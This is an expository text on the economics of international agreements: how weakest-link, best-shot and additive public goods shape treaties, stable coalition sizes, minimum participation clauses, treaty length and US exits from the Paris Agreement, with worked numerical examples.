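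The weakest link can be a single region within a country. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a polio vaccination drive, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs. By then the global campaign had spent more than $3 billion over 16 years. According to Miller and colleagues, before WHO persuaded the local leaders to rejoin, polio spread from Nigeria to nine countries that had been free of it.

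### Treaties for weakest-link goods

Identical countries would hardly need a treaty to provide a weakest-link good. In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) studied what happens when some countries want more of the good than others. They found that cooperation fails without payments between countries, but that with them even an agreement among all countries can be stable.

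The three countries from before show why. Suppose one unit of the good is worth 1 to country A, 4 to B and 7 to C, with costs as in the running example. Acting in its own interest, each country would provide at most that same number of units. Without an agreement, A provides 1 unit and the others match it. The combined payoff is highest when all three provide 4.

| Country | Payoff if all provide 1 | Payoff if all provide 4 | Payoff if this country leaves the agreement |
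|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6.5 | 20 | 14.4 |
| Total | 10.5 | 24 | 22.9 |

If A leaves, the level falls back to 1. If B leaves, A and C still aim for 4 and B matches them. If C leaves, A and B aim for only 2.5. Without payments, A will not agree to provide 4, because its payoff would fall by 4.5. C gains 5.6 by staying in the agreement, so it can pay A the 4.5 and still be better off.

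In a working paper, Caparrós and Finus (2016) test stability by making the same comparison for any number of countries. Payments can hold an agreement together if its members' combined payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving. A weakest-link agreement can pass this test more easily than one in which contributions add up, because a country that leaves cannot enjoy more of the good than it provides itself. But Caparrós and Finus found that the differences between countries that make an agreement stable tend to occur where cooperation gains little.

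### Asteroid defence

Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, included asteroid deflection among the public goods that countries have different incentives to supply. One successful mission protects everyone, and a single state may be able to carry it out. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened that orbit by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

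A large country can justify such a mission without a treaty. If an impact would cost the United States $1 trillion, a mission at DART's price is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of impact by 1 in 3,000. A real deflection could cost much more, but even a $10 billion mission would be worthwhile if it removed a 1 per cent risk.

The best-shot formula leaves out the chance of failure. If each mission independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, adding a backup raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 96 per cent. Missions can also interfere with each other, and a push that is too weak may move the point of impact from one country to another. The few states able to launch a mission therefore need to agree in advance on who acts, who provides the backup and who compensates a country put at risk. They can do this without waiting for nearly 200 governments to ratify a treaty.

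### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles released high in the atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world this way by about half a degree for a time. Releasing the particles deliberately would probably cost billions of dollars a year, which many governments could afford. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), because the country that wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone.

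Suppose countries A, B and C want 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 degrees of cooling, and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and the amount it wants. If the direct cost of adding particles is negligible, C adds them until cooling reaches 0.7 degrees.

| Cooling, in tenths of a degree | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 49 | 66 |
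| 4 (lowest total loss) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 (C decides alone) | 36 | 9 | 0 | 45 |

Here C's decision is better for the group than no geoengineering, though A is much worse off. If B also wanted only 1, C's decision would be worse for the group, with a total loss of 72 compared with 51 without any cooling. As under the best-shot rule, the keenest country sets the level, but while every country wants what an asteroid mission provides, a country can supply more geoengineering than the others want.

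Weitzman proposed that countries vote on how much to cool the planet, with the required supermajority depending on how the harm from too much cooling compares with the harm from too little. In his model, the right voting rule produces the best outcome for the group. The model includes no way to make a powerful country accept a vote it has lost, so a treaty would still need to make restraint worthwhile for the country most tempted to act.

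### Classifying a new problem

Negotiators who misjudge how contributions combine will design the wrong treaty. Climate treaties can let one country cut emissions more so that another can cut less, because only the total matters. The same flexibility would ruin an eradication campaign, which fails if any one country does too little. Waiting for every country to agree before acting on climate change would wrongly treat it as a weakest-link problem. Each government would have a veto, even though cuts by the others would help without it. Dividing an asteroid mission equally among all states would delay it without adding protection. Subsidies for geoengineering would strengthen an incentive to deploy it that may already be too strong.

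One problem can also contain several kinds of good. In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett noted that when one country controls a disease better, others have less reason to do so, because they import fewer infections. Control therefore invites free-riding, while eradication of the same disease may need only coordination. Climate policy likewise includes emission cuts, which add up, and inventions that need to succeed only once. The parts of AI safety may differ in the same way, so an analyst should ask the following questions about each task separately:

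1. If one country did nothing, could others make up for it by doing more? If they could, contributions add up, possibly with weights. If they could not, the good has a weakest link.
2. If one country did the whole job, would anything remain for the others to do? If not, it is a best-shot good.
3. Are contributions worthless until they reach a certain total? If so, there is a threshold, and it matters whether governments know where it lies.
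4. Could one country supply more than others want? If so, the treaty has to restrain the keenest country.
5. Does the treaty require states to refrain from something? If so, the analyst has to find out whether the harm depends on the total or on the worst offender.
6. Would the country whose contribution matters most gain by making it, and is it able to? A country that would gain but lacks the means needs money or expertise. One that is able but would lose needs compensation or a penalty, and one that would gain only if others acted needs assurance that they will.

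## Calculating how many countries will stay in a treaty

When contributions add up, as they do for carbon dioxide, every country would like the others to make the cuts. A country may still sign a treaty, because the other signatories cut more when it joins. Economists calculate how many countries will sign by modeling membership as a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join. The signatories then choose the abatement that maximizes their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own.

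A treaty with *m* signatories is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: a signatory gets at least as much as it would get by leaving the other *m* − 1.
- External stability: an outsider gets at least as much as it would get as signatory number *m* + 1.

The idea comes from research on cartels. Firms in a cartel hold back output to keep the price high, and a firm outside can sell as much as it likes at that price. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace the two conditions to a 1983 article on cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors. Hoel (1992), Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) then applied them to pollution.

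Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, lists the usual assumptions. There is a single treaty, which any country may join. Governments decide whether to join once and at the same time, countries don't pay each other, and signatories do what they promised. A country considering whether to leave expects the other members to stay but adjust their abatement. If it expected more departures to follow, a larger treaty might be stable.

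### Why the running example stops at three

Take the ten countries from before, with *b* = *c* = 1. A unit of abatement by any signatory benefits all *m* of them, so each signatory abates *m* units. Each outsider still abates 1. Total abatement is then *m*² + 10 − *m*, and subtracting each country's own costs gives the payoffs:

- a signatory gets *m*²/2 + 10 − *m*
- an outsider gets *m*² + 9.5 − *m*

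| Signatories | Payoff to a signatory | What it would get by leaving | Payoff to an outsider | Combined payoff of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | – | 500 |

Two countries gain by forming a treaty. A third gets 11.5 whether it joins or not, and economists usually assume that an indifferent country joins. A fourth would get 14 if it joined and 15.5 if it didn't, so it stays out. Barrett worked through the same example in the FAO text, with payoffs 400 times as large.

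The result doesn't depend on there being ten countries. With *n* countries, a signatory stays if

*m*²/2 + *n* − *m* ≥ (*m* − 1)² + *n* − ½ − (*m* − 1)

The *n* cancels, and the inequality simplifies to (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only when *m* is between 1 and 3. The same steps show that no outsider gains by joining once *m* is 2 or more. A stable treaty therefore has two or three signatories, and exactly three if indifferent countries join. This result is the same whether the world has ten countries or two hundred, and for any values of *b* and *c*.

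Karp and Simon's *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (2012) explains the result by splitting the effect of joining into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its abatement from 1 to *m* − 1, the level of the existing signatories. This leaves it worse off by (*m* − 2)²/2. Then all *m* signatories abate one more unit each, because they now take the newcomer's benefit into account. The newcomer always gains ½ from this second step. That gain exactly offsets the third signatory's first-step loss of ½, but the loss is 2 for the fourth signatory and 32 for the tenth.

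Three signatories raise the combined payoff from 95 to 143, a gain of 48. Full cooperation would add 405, so the treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. For *n* countries, Karp and Simon give this share as 12(*n* − 2)/[*n*(*n* − 1)²], which is 45 per cent for five countries, 3 per cent for twenty and 0.03 per cent for two hundred.

Outsiders do better than signatories, so each country would prefer that others formed the treaty. Barrett points out that the decision whether to join is therefore a game of chicken, even though the underlying decision to abate is a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries are identical, the model cannot predict which ones will sign. If they decide in turn, the first ones stay out and leave the last few to form the treaty. According to Karp and Simon, laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction that few countries will join.

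Real countries differ, but this does not help much without payments between them. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), cited by Grabisch and colleagues, found that large stable coalitions need members that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries would contribute little to the total cut in emissions.

### Large treaties and small gains

Some treaties have far more than three members, and Barrett's game with two choices shows when this can happen. A defector gets β*z* and a cooperator gets −γ + δ*z*, where *z* is the number of countries that cooperate. Signatories gain by cooperating only if there are more than γ/δ of them, and the stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members above that ratio. If any member left, the others would stop cooperating too.

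The table shows five countries with β = δ = 3.

| Cost of cooperating, γ | Stable number of signatories | Combined gain from the stable treaty | Combined gain if all five cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

As the cost of cooperation rises, more countries sign. At a cost of 4, cooperation is worthwhile for as few as two signatories, so the other three can free-ride. At a cost of 13, it is worthwhile only if all five take part, so no country can leave without ending the treaty. But full membership then adds only 10 to the combined payoff, less than half of what the two-member treaty added in the first row.

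Barrett concluded that a treaty can hold nearly all countries to full cooperation only when the total gain is small. Two decades later, De Zeeuw (2015) reviewed the field in *International environmental agreements* and described the basic picture similarly.

"Small" here refers to the gain from cooperation, not the value of the good itself. The ozone layer is very valuable, but the treaty added less because industrial countries wanted a ban anyway.

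### How much depends on the shape of costs and benefits

The number three comes from a particular formula. The FAO text also gives results for other assumptions.

| Value of an extra unit of abatement | Cost of an extra unit | Stable number of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Rises steadily | 3, or 2 if there are only two countries |
| Constant | Rises faster and faster | 2 |
| Falls as abatement grows | Rises steadily | Anywhere from none to all |
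| Falls as abatement grows | Constant | None |

In the last case, outsiders cut their abatement by one unit for every unit the signatories add, as long as they have any left to cut, so a treaty achieves nothing. In the third case, many countries may sign, but Barrett found that when the total number of countries is large, this happens only if full cooperation would add very little benefit.

The order of moves also matters in the third case. In the running example it makes no difference, because outsiders abate 1 unit whatever the signatories do. If an extra unit is worth less when others abate more, outsiders respond to the signatories' choice. A coalition that commits first can then abate less and leave outsiders to make up part of the difference, which makes membership more attractive.

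Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, showed that this advantage is smaller than it had seemed. They solved the model with a leading coalition algebraically and found that, with more than four countries, there is exactly one stable treaty, and it has two, three or four members. Its signatories' welfare is close to the lowest it would be at any treaty size. Earlier work found larger coalitions partly because it left out physical limits. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, point out that models like Barrett's lack a constraint to keep production from becoming negative. Coalitions of more than four countries can still be stable when emissions reach their lowest possible level.

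Diamantoudi and colleagues then let countries choose emissions and abatement separately. When abatement was cheap, large coalitions were possible, even one of all countries, but countries would have abated nearly as much on their own. When abatement was expensive and damage was high, a large coalition was possible only if its members had negative net emissions, which the economists ruled out as impossible.

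Karp and Simon challenged the pessimism more directly. They proved that no stable treaty has more than three members if each unit of abatement is worth the same and the marginal cost (the cost of the next unit) rises at a steady or increasing rate. But a treaty of any size can be stable if marginal cost rises more slowly at high levels of abatement.

A change to the running example shows this. Suppose an invention makes abatement beyond 9 units cheaper, so that marginal cost rises by only 1/64 for each further unit. Nine signatories still abate 9 units each. If the tenth country joins, all ten raise their abatement to 73 units. The tenth country gets 81.5 whether it joins or stays out, so it joins, and the treaty achieves full cooperation. A treaty with three members also remains stable, and the model does not determine which of the two will form.

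A cost curve of this kind is plausible when countries can choose between technologies. Karp and Simon adapt an earlier model of coal, gas and solar power to show how a second technology can support a large treaty. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country. A country can abate half a unit by switching from coal to gas at a cost of 0.9, or a whole unit by switching to solar power at a cost of 4.95. Nine signatories would choose solar power, and each would get 9 − 4.95 = 4.05. If one left, the other eight would use gas because it would leave them slightly better off than solar power. The country that left would then get only 4, so it does better by staying.

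Small changes in the cost of solar power would break this treaty. If solar power cost 5.05, a signatory would get 3.95 and would do better to leave. If it cost 4.85, the other eight would keep using solar power after a signatory left, so leaving would again be better. Karp and Simon acknowledge that large treaties can be sensitive to such values. Their result refutes the claim that self-enforcing treaties must be small, but a negotiator would need to know the costs very precisely to rely on it.

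### Threats that countries would rather not carry out

The membership game is played only once, whereas real governments meet again and can punish one another. Suppose the ten countries play the running example every year. They agree to abate 10 units each, and to go back to 1 unit each forever if anyone cheats, a strategy game theorists call "grim". A country that cheats gets 90.5 instead of 50 in the first year, a gain of 40.5, and then loses 40.5 in every later year. It benefits from cheating only if it values a payoff next year at less than half the same payoff this year. Barrett shows in the FAO text that this holds for any number of countries, so repetition appears to solve the problem.

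But the punishment hurts the countries that impose it. After one country cheats, the other nine also get 9.5 a year instead of 50, and all ten would gain by agreeing to start again. A government that expects a fresh start has little reason to fear being punished for cheating. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the countries that have to punish a country that cheats would not, as a group, prefer to forgive it.

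Barrett looked for a punishment that passes this test and used a strategy called "getting even". A country cooperates unless it has defected less often than any of the others. If one country defects once, it must then cooperate for one period while all the others defect. During that period each punisher gets β from the offender's effort. If they forgave the offender and everyone cooperated, each would get −γ + δ*N*. They will carry out the punishment only if β is at least as large, which means that

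*N* ≤ (β + γ)/δ

This limit varies widely in Barrett's examples. With β = δ = 3 and γ = 4, only two countries can sustain full cooperation. With β = 2, δ = 3 and γ = 10, four can. With β = δ = 1 and γ = 149, the limit is 150 countries, but each would give up 149 to receive 150. Barrett also proved that no milder punishment would work for a larger group. If only some countries punished, those that kept cooperating would lose out and want to renegotiate.

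The same trade-off appears in Barrett's model of rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve biodiversity and can free-ride on one another's payments. The table shows how many rich countries can sustain full cooperation as conservation becomes cheaper, and how much full cooperation would add with twenty rich countries.

| How fast conservation costs rise | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gain from full cooperation among twenty |
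|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,823 |
| 1 | 7 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |

All twenty countries can cooperate fully only in the last two rows, where they would gain almost nothing from it. But these limits apply only to full cooperation. When there are too many countries for that, the repeated game doesn't determine what happens, and a treaty with more modest commitments might still hold.

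### Treaties that nearly every country has joined

Many environmental treaties have far more members than these models allow. About 150 countries signed the conventions on climate and biological diversity in 1992. Barrett observed that this number could mean either that the conventions achieve nearly full cooperation or that they only write down what governments would have done anyway.

A treaty's membership does not show how much it achieves. In the running example, a treaty that required 1 unit of abatement from each country could attract all ten. None would gain by leaving and all would comply, but each would still get a payoff of 9.5, the same as without a treaty. The small-coalition result applies to treaties whose members maximize their joint payoff, which few real treaties require. Finus notes that only 38 states accepted emission limits when the Kyoto Protocol added them to the climate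 convention in 1997.

High compliance is ambiguous for the same reason. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally keep their treaties because international law requires it. They noted that treaties seldom provide for sanctions, governments seldom use those that exist, and sanctions probably wouldn't work. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply without sanctions because they avoid agreements that would be burdensome to keep. They thought deeper cooperation would need enforcement that states are unwilling or unable to provide.

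Barrett examined the dispute using a two-stage game that adopts Chayes and Chayes's main premise by assuming every signatory complies automatically. With five countries, β = δ = 3 and γ = 4, only two sign, and the other three free-ride without breaking any promise. Chayes and Chayes could therefore be right that compliance is no problem but wrong that treaties don't need sanctions, which may be necessary to make countries join. Downs and colleagues could be right that most cooperation is shallow, though Barrett thought free-riding by outsiders might explain this better than weak enforcement does.

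The absence of sanctions in practice is also weak evidence that treaties don't need them, because if a threat is credible, nobody breaks the treaty and the threat never has to be carried out. But this doesn't explain why so few treaties contain such threats, a fact that fits Downs and colleagues' account better. Deciding between the two sides requires knowing what members would have done without the treaty.

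### The United States leaves the Paris Agreement

In the model, when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members also abate less because they no longer take that country's benefit into account. If one of ten countries leaves a treaty that all ten had joined, it cuts its abatement from 10 units to 1, and the other nine each cut theirs from 10 to 9. Total abatement falls by 18 units, and the countries that stayed account for half of that drop.

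The 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate pledges, offers a rough check on these calculations because the United States has left it twice. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists the dates.

| Step | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump announces the exit | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
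| United States rejoins | 19 February 2021 | – |

With its second exit, the United States joined Iran, Libya and Yemen outside the agreement. On 7 January 2026, Trump announced that the country would also leave the UN climate convention.

No other country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by the time of its second exit, according to *A race to the bottom US officially leaves Paris climate agreement*. After the United States first announced its withdrawal, the European Commission said in February 2018 that the European Union would sign no trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* (2026) reports that after the second announcement, 194 countries reaffirmed their commitment at the UN climate conference in Brazil. Such statements are easy to make, so countries' emissions are better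 evidence of their commitment.

ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports UN Environment Programme figures showing that emissions in the United States rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, mainly because of higher electricity demand and a return to coal. The other economies in the top twenty all either cut their carbon pollution or slowed its growth. One would not expect this if they had been making large cuts in return for American membership. Bilal and Känzig estimate that the United States suffers nearly a fifth of the world's climate damage, so members that had been maximizing their joint payoff would have reduced their abatement by nearly a fifth.

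The evidence is still limited. The second US exit took effect only after 2025 had ended, and power stations and car fleets change slowly. Governments might also have promised more if the United States had stayed. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion below the year before, but notes that the uncertainty is too great to tell whether they fell.

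If other countries did keep their policies unchanged, the most likely explanation is that the Paris Agreement had committed them to little more than what was already in their own interests. Its pledges are modest. According to Carbon Brief, fulfilling all of them would lower world emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Limiting warming to a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C would require a cut of 45 per cent. A government that pledged only what it would have done anyway has no extra cuts to withdraw when another country leaves, and it has little reason to leave the agreement itself.

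## Setting the treaty's depth, length and minimum membership

The three-country result assumes that signatories always choose the abatement that maximizes their combined payoff, and that a country thinking of leaving expects the rest to carry on without it. Negotiators can instead require less abatement, set a minimum number of members before anyone has to act, or choose how long the commitments last. Each choice affects membership by changing what a country gets if it stays out.

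### Asking for less

In the running example, each of *m* signatories abates *m* units. Suppose they agree to count only a share α of the joint benefit of each unit, so that each abates α × *m*. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, analysed this rule, and Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, likewise argued that modest targets can explain higher participation and more successful treaties. With the payoffs of the running example, a signatory stays if

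α(2*m* − 1) − α²*m*²/2 ≥ ½

When α is 1, this gives the usual limit of three. Lower shares allow larger treaties.

| Share of joint benefit counted, α | Stable number of signatories | Abatement by each signatory | Total abatement | Payoff to a signatory | Payoff to an outsider | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 0.65 | 5 | 3.25 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 184 |
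| 0.48 | 7 | 3.36 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 26.0 | 224 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 | – | 289 |

With a share of 0.35, all ten countries join and total abatement more than doubles. The treaty achieves about 48 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 12 per cent for the ambitious treaty of three. Each country abates 3.5 units, which is far below the 10 that would maximize the ten countries' combined payoff but slightly more than each signatory provides in the treaty of three. Lowering the share further would only reduce abatement, since every country has already joined. At a share of 0.1, each country would abate 1 unit, the same as without a treaty.

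The result depends on how the others respond to a departure. If one of the ten leaves, the other nine reduce their abatement from 3.5 to 3.15 units each, and the country that left gets a payoff of 28.85, just less than the 28.875 it had as a member. If the treaty instead fixed abatement at 3.5 units per member regardless of how many members remained, a country could leave and get 32. Negotiators therefore need a formula that ties targets to the number of members, or some other way to make leaving unattractive. Members also have to resist deepening the treaty later. All ten would gain if each abated 10 units instead of 3.5, but any one of them would then do better by leaving.

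Finus found that outsiders will join a weakened version of an existing treaty only if total abatement rises, because otherwise they would spend more on abatement and gain nothing. When they do join, every country benefits. If no treaty exists yet, countries could in principle settle on one that is worse than a small, ambitious treaty, though this doesn't happen with payoffs like those in the running example.

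Harstad links a treaty's depth to how countries negotiate it. A country that sets its own pledge, as under the Paris Agreement, may offer somewhat more than it would choose alone, to reduce the risk that others reject the treaty or fail to comply. In the model, the country acts as if it gave other members' payoffs a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and a treaty can then have up to 1 + 2/*w* members, or five if *w* is one half.

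Shallow treaties lose their advantage if many countries would take part at any depth. Suppose eight of the ten are committed in this way. If they fully maximize their joint payoff, they each abate 8 units, which brings total abatement by all ten countries to 66. Each of the eight then gets 34, more than the 28.9 it would get in the shallow treaty of ten. Harstad suggests that the world moved from Kyoto's binding targets to Paris's pledges because emerging economies had made more countries important to recruit, while fewer of the original members remained committed. This interpretation is plausible, but it can't be tested properly with only two global climate agreements to compare.

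### Requiring a minimum number of members

A minimum participation clause greatly reduces the payoff from staying out. Suppose a treaty requires 10 units from each country but takes effect only if all ten join. Each country gets 50 by joining. If one refuses, the treaty fails and that country gets 9.5, instead of the 81.5 it would get by free-riding on the other nine. Every country is therefore pivotal. Finus noted that almost all past environmental agreements contain such a clause. These clauses can also reassure governments. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes them as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. In a stag hunt, they let a government ratify without the risk of acting alone.

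If one country refuses anyway, the other nine can respect the clause and get 9.5 each, or waive it and get 41.5 each. A country that expects the others to waive the clause does best by refusing. A clause that governs only when the treaty takes effect also doesn't stop a member from leaving afterwards.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled countries that set a treaty's minimum membership themselves before deciding whether to join. They found that countries will accept this constraint, and that it can support a treaty that only some of them join. Countries outside the treaty can then free-ride, which experiments suggest people are reluctant to accept.

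Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put people in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or contribute, and each contributed point gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Players first said whether they would join an organization whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organization formed only if all of them approved it. Its members shared a cost of 2 points.

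| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to a non-member who contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three volunteers are the smallest group that gains by going ahead. If one of the three drops out, the remaining two would lose by continuing, so each of the three is pivotal. With four volunteers, one can drop out and earn 44 points, provided the other three still approve. Players who cared only about their own points should therefore end up with three members and one free-rider. In a second version, each contributed point paid everyone 0.65 points, and the predicted number of members was two.

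| | Points worth 0.4 | Points worth 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number of members | 3 | 2 |
| Share of organizations that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Approval rate with three volunteers | 23% | 37% |
| Approval rate with four volunteers | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option to organize | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution without it | 5.0 | 12.4 |

Players behaved as if they had agreed to form an organization only if everyone joined. This made free-riding unattractive, and groups that could organize contributed more, although the difference in the 0.65 version was not statistically significant. But groups also gave up earnings, often rejecting an organization of three that would have paid its members more than having none. Over all rounds, they formed an organization only 43 and 61 per cent of the time in the two versions.

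*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports later experiments in which players voted on the minimum. The clause worked very well when the group's best outcome required every player to join. When it required only some players to join, others often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions. Both experiments suggest that a minimum close to full membership is more credible than standard theory implies, and that a lower one can fail because it openly permits free-riding.

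Governments may be less willing than laboratory players to give up large gains because a deal seems unfair. Kosfeld and colleagues point to Australia's environment minister, who said in 2001 that the Kyoto Protocol would not succeed without the United States. The remark could reflect resentment of a free-rider or a judgement that too few members remained.

### Using a short treaty as a threat

A long treaty gives countries time to build clean energy, but it also fixes their targets before they know how harmful emissions will be. Battaglini and Harstad showed in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2012; journal version 2016) that the choice of length can also keep countries in the treaty.

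In their model, a treaty limits emissions but leaves investment in clean capacity to each country. As a treaty nears its end, a country with more clean capacity can expect a stricter emission limit in the next negotiations. Much of the benefit of its investment will go to other countries, so it invests too little. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* presents a version of the model that fits the running example. Each country can cut emissions by saving energy now and by building clean capacity for the next period. Suppose both methods have the costs and benefits used so far, and countries value next period's payoffs at 90 per cent of the same payoffs now. Under full cooperation, a country gets 50 from energy saving and 0.9 × 50 = 45 from clean capacity, or 95 per period. If one country stays out, its payoff depends on the length of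 the treaty that the other nine sign.

| Choice | Payoff from energy saving | Payoff from clean capacity | Total for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the other nine | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Stay out while they sign a permanent treaty | 81.5 | 73.4 | 154.9 |
| Stay out while they sign for one period | 81.5 | 8.6 | 90.1 |

Under a one-period treaty, the hold-up problem leads each of the nine countries to build only 1 unit of clean capacity instead of 9. The outsider then has little investment to free-ride on, so it does better by joining.

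The nine would also choose the short treaty in their own interest. It gives each of them about 50 now and 95 in every later period, once the tenth country has returned. A permanent treaty of nine would give each of them 79 in every period. Valued at the start, the short treaty is worth 905 to each of the nine and the permanent one 789. Because the nine gain by carrying out the threat, it is more credible than a threat to abandon cooperation. With these numbers, a treaty could keep as many as 21 members.

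In the model, if the treaty also set investment targets, the hold-up problem would disappear and at most three countries would join. The same limit applies if negotiators fix the treaty's length in advance, so they should choose the length only after they know who has joined. Treaties of two or three countries are also stable in the model, and a large one forms only if governments expect it to.

The result also depends on technology. If the cost of clean capacity rose twice as fast, less investment would be at stake and the limit would fall from 21 countries to four. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, a 2023 paper with the same main title, Eichner and Kollenbach objected that countries can build some clean technologies quickly enough to use them before the treaty expires, so they have no reason to hold back investment. Solar and onshore wind capacity takes less than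 two years to build, while offshore wind farms take between 4 and 13. Solar and onshore wind were also cheaper in 2019, at $57 and $50 per megawatt-hour, compared with $89 for offshore wind.

If the example also includes a quick technology with the same costs and benefits as energy saving, a member of the ten-country treaty gets 145 per period. A country that stays out gets about 172 even if the others sign for only one period, because it free-rides on their quick investments too. The largest stable treaty then has four members, or three if the quick technology's costs rise only half as fast. Eichner and Kollenbach show that the threat depends on slow technologies remaining important, though they don't rule out large treaties.

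Harstad describes an alternative that doesn't need the hold-up problem. In 2021, Eugen Kováč and Robert Schmidt found that treaties can be large if, when a country refuses to join, the others cannot sign a treaty lasting only one period. In the original running example, without investment, if one country refuses, the other nine must either commit permanently and get 41.5 each period, or wait. Waiting gives them 9.5 now and 50 in each later period if the tenth country then joins. Countries that value the next period at more than about 79 per cent of the present will wait, and the country that refused gets 9.5 instead of 81.5. The nine would then have good reason not to waive a full-membership clause. But this requires that they cannot cooperate temporarily while they wait, which is hard to guarantee because governments can sign whatever agreements they like.

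### Expecting others to leave

The nine countries that carry on after a departure may not stay together either. Under farsighted stability, a country deciding whether to leave considers who else would leave after it. Suppose countries can leave but not rejoin, and departures continue until the treaty reaches a stable size. As before, a treaty of three is stable and a treaty of four is not. If a country leaves a treaty of five, another will follow, so the first ends up outside a treaty of three. It would get 15.5 there, compared with 17.5 in the treaty of five, so it stays.

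| Members | Payoff to a member | Size after departures end | Payoff to the first country to leave | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 17.5 | 3 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 7 | 27.5 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 8 | 34 | 5 | 29.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 41.5 | 8 | 65.5 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 65.5 | No |

A treaty of eight achieves 76 per cent of the possible gain. With more countries in the world, the same steps give 12 and 18 as the next stable sizes. Harstad, citing Ray and Vohra, gives the stable sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. The sizes 13 and 20 replace 12 and 18 if countries that leave can form their own treaties, which makes leaving more attractive. In a world of twelve countries, for example, each gets 72 if all join one treaty. If they split into treaties of eight and three, the country outside both would get 73.5, so a treaty of twelve is not stable. A treaty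 of thirteen is stable because no such split is attractive enough to make a country leave.

This reasoning assumes that the treaty shrinks before the first country to leave can benefit much. If a country leaves a treaty of eight and the other seven take a year to react, it gets 51.5 instead of 34 in that year. Once the treaty has shrunk to five, it gets 4.5 a year less than if it had stayed. A government that values next year's payoff at less than about 80 per cent of this year's would leave. The American exits from the Paris Agreement set off no such chain of departures, so a government would have little reason to fear one.

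de Zeeuw (2008), in *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements*, combined foresight with the gradual adjustment of emissions. Large and small stable treaties were both still possible, but only if the costs of emissions were relatively unimportant compared with those of abatement. Foresight thus helps least where emissions do the most harm. Later work, including a 2018 paper by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, has continued to study foresight, but even the simple version doesn't predict whether three, five or eight countries will sign.

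*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models farsighted countries that can repeatedly sign and cancel agreements, including agreements between existing groups. Heitzig proved that a global agreement, once reached, lasts no matter how much or little countries value the future. The proof that countries reach one covers only some cases, such as when there are three countries, or when all countries prefer any global agreement to any smaller arrangement. In other cases, countries might keep forming and dissolving partial agreements, because those that benefit most from the current arrangement can veto a global deal. It is not known whether this can go on forever.

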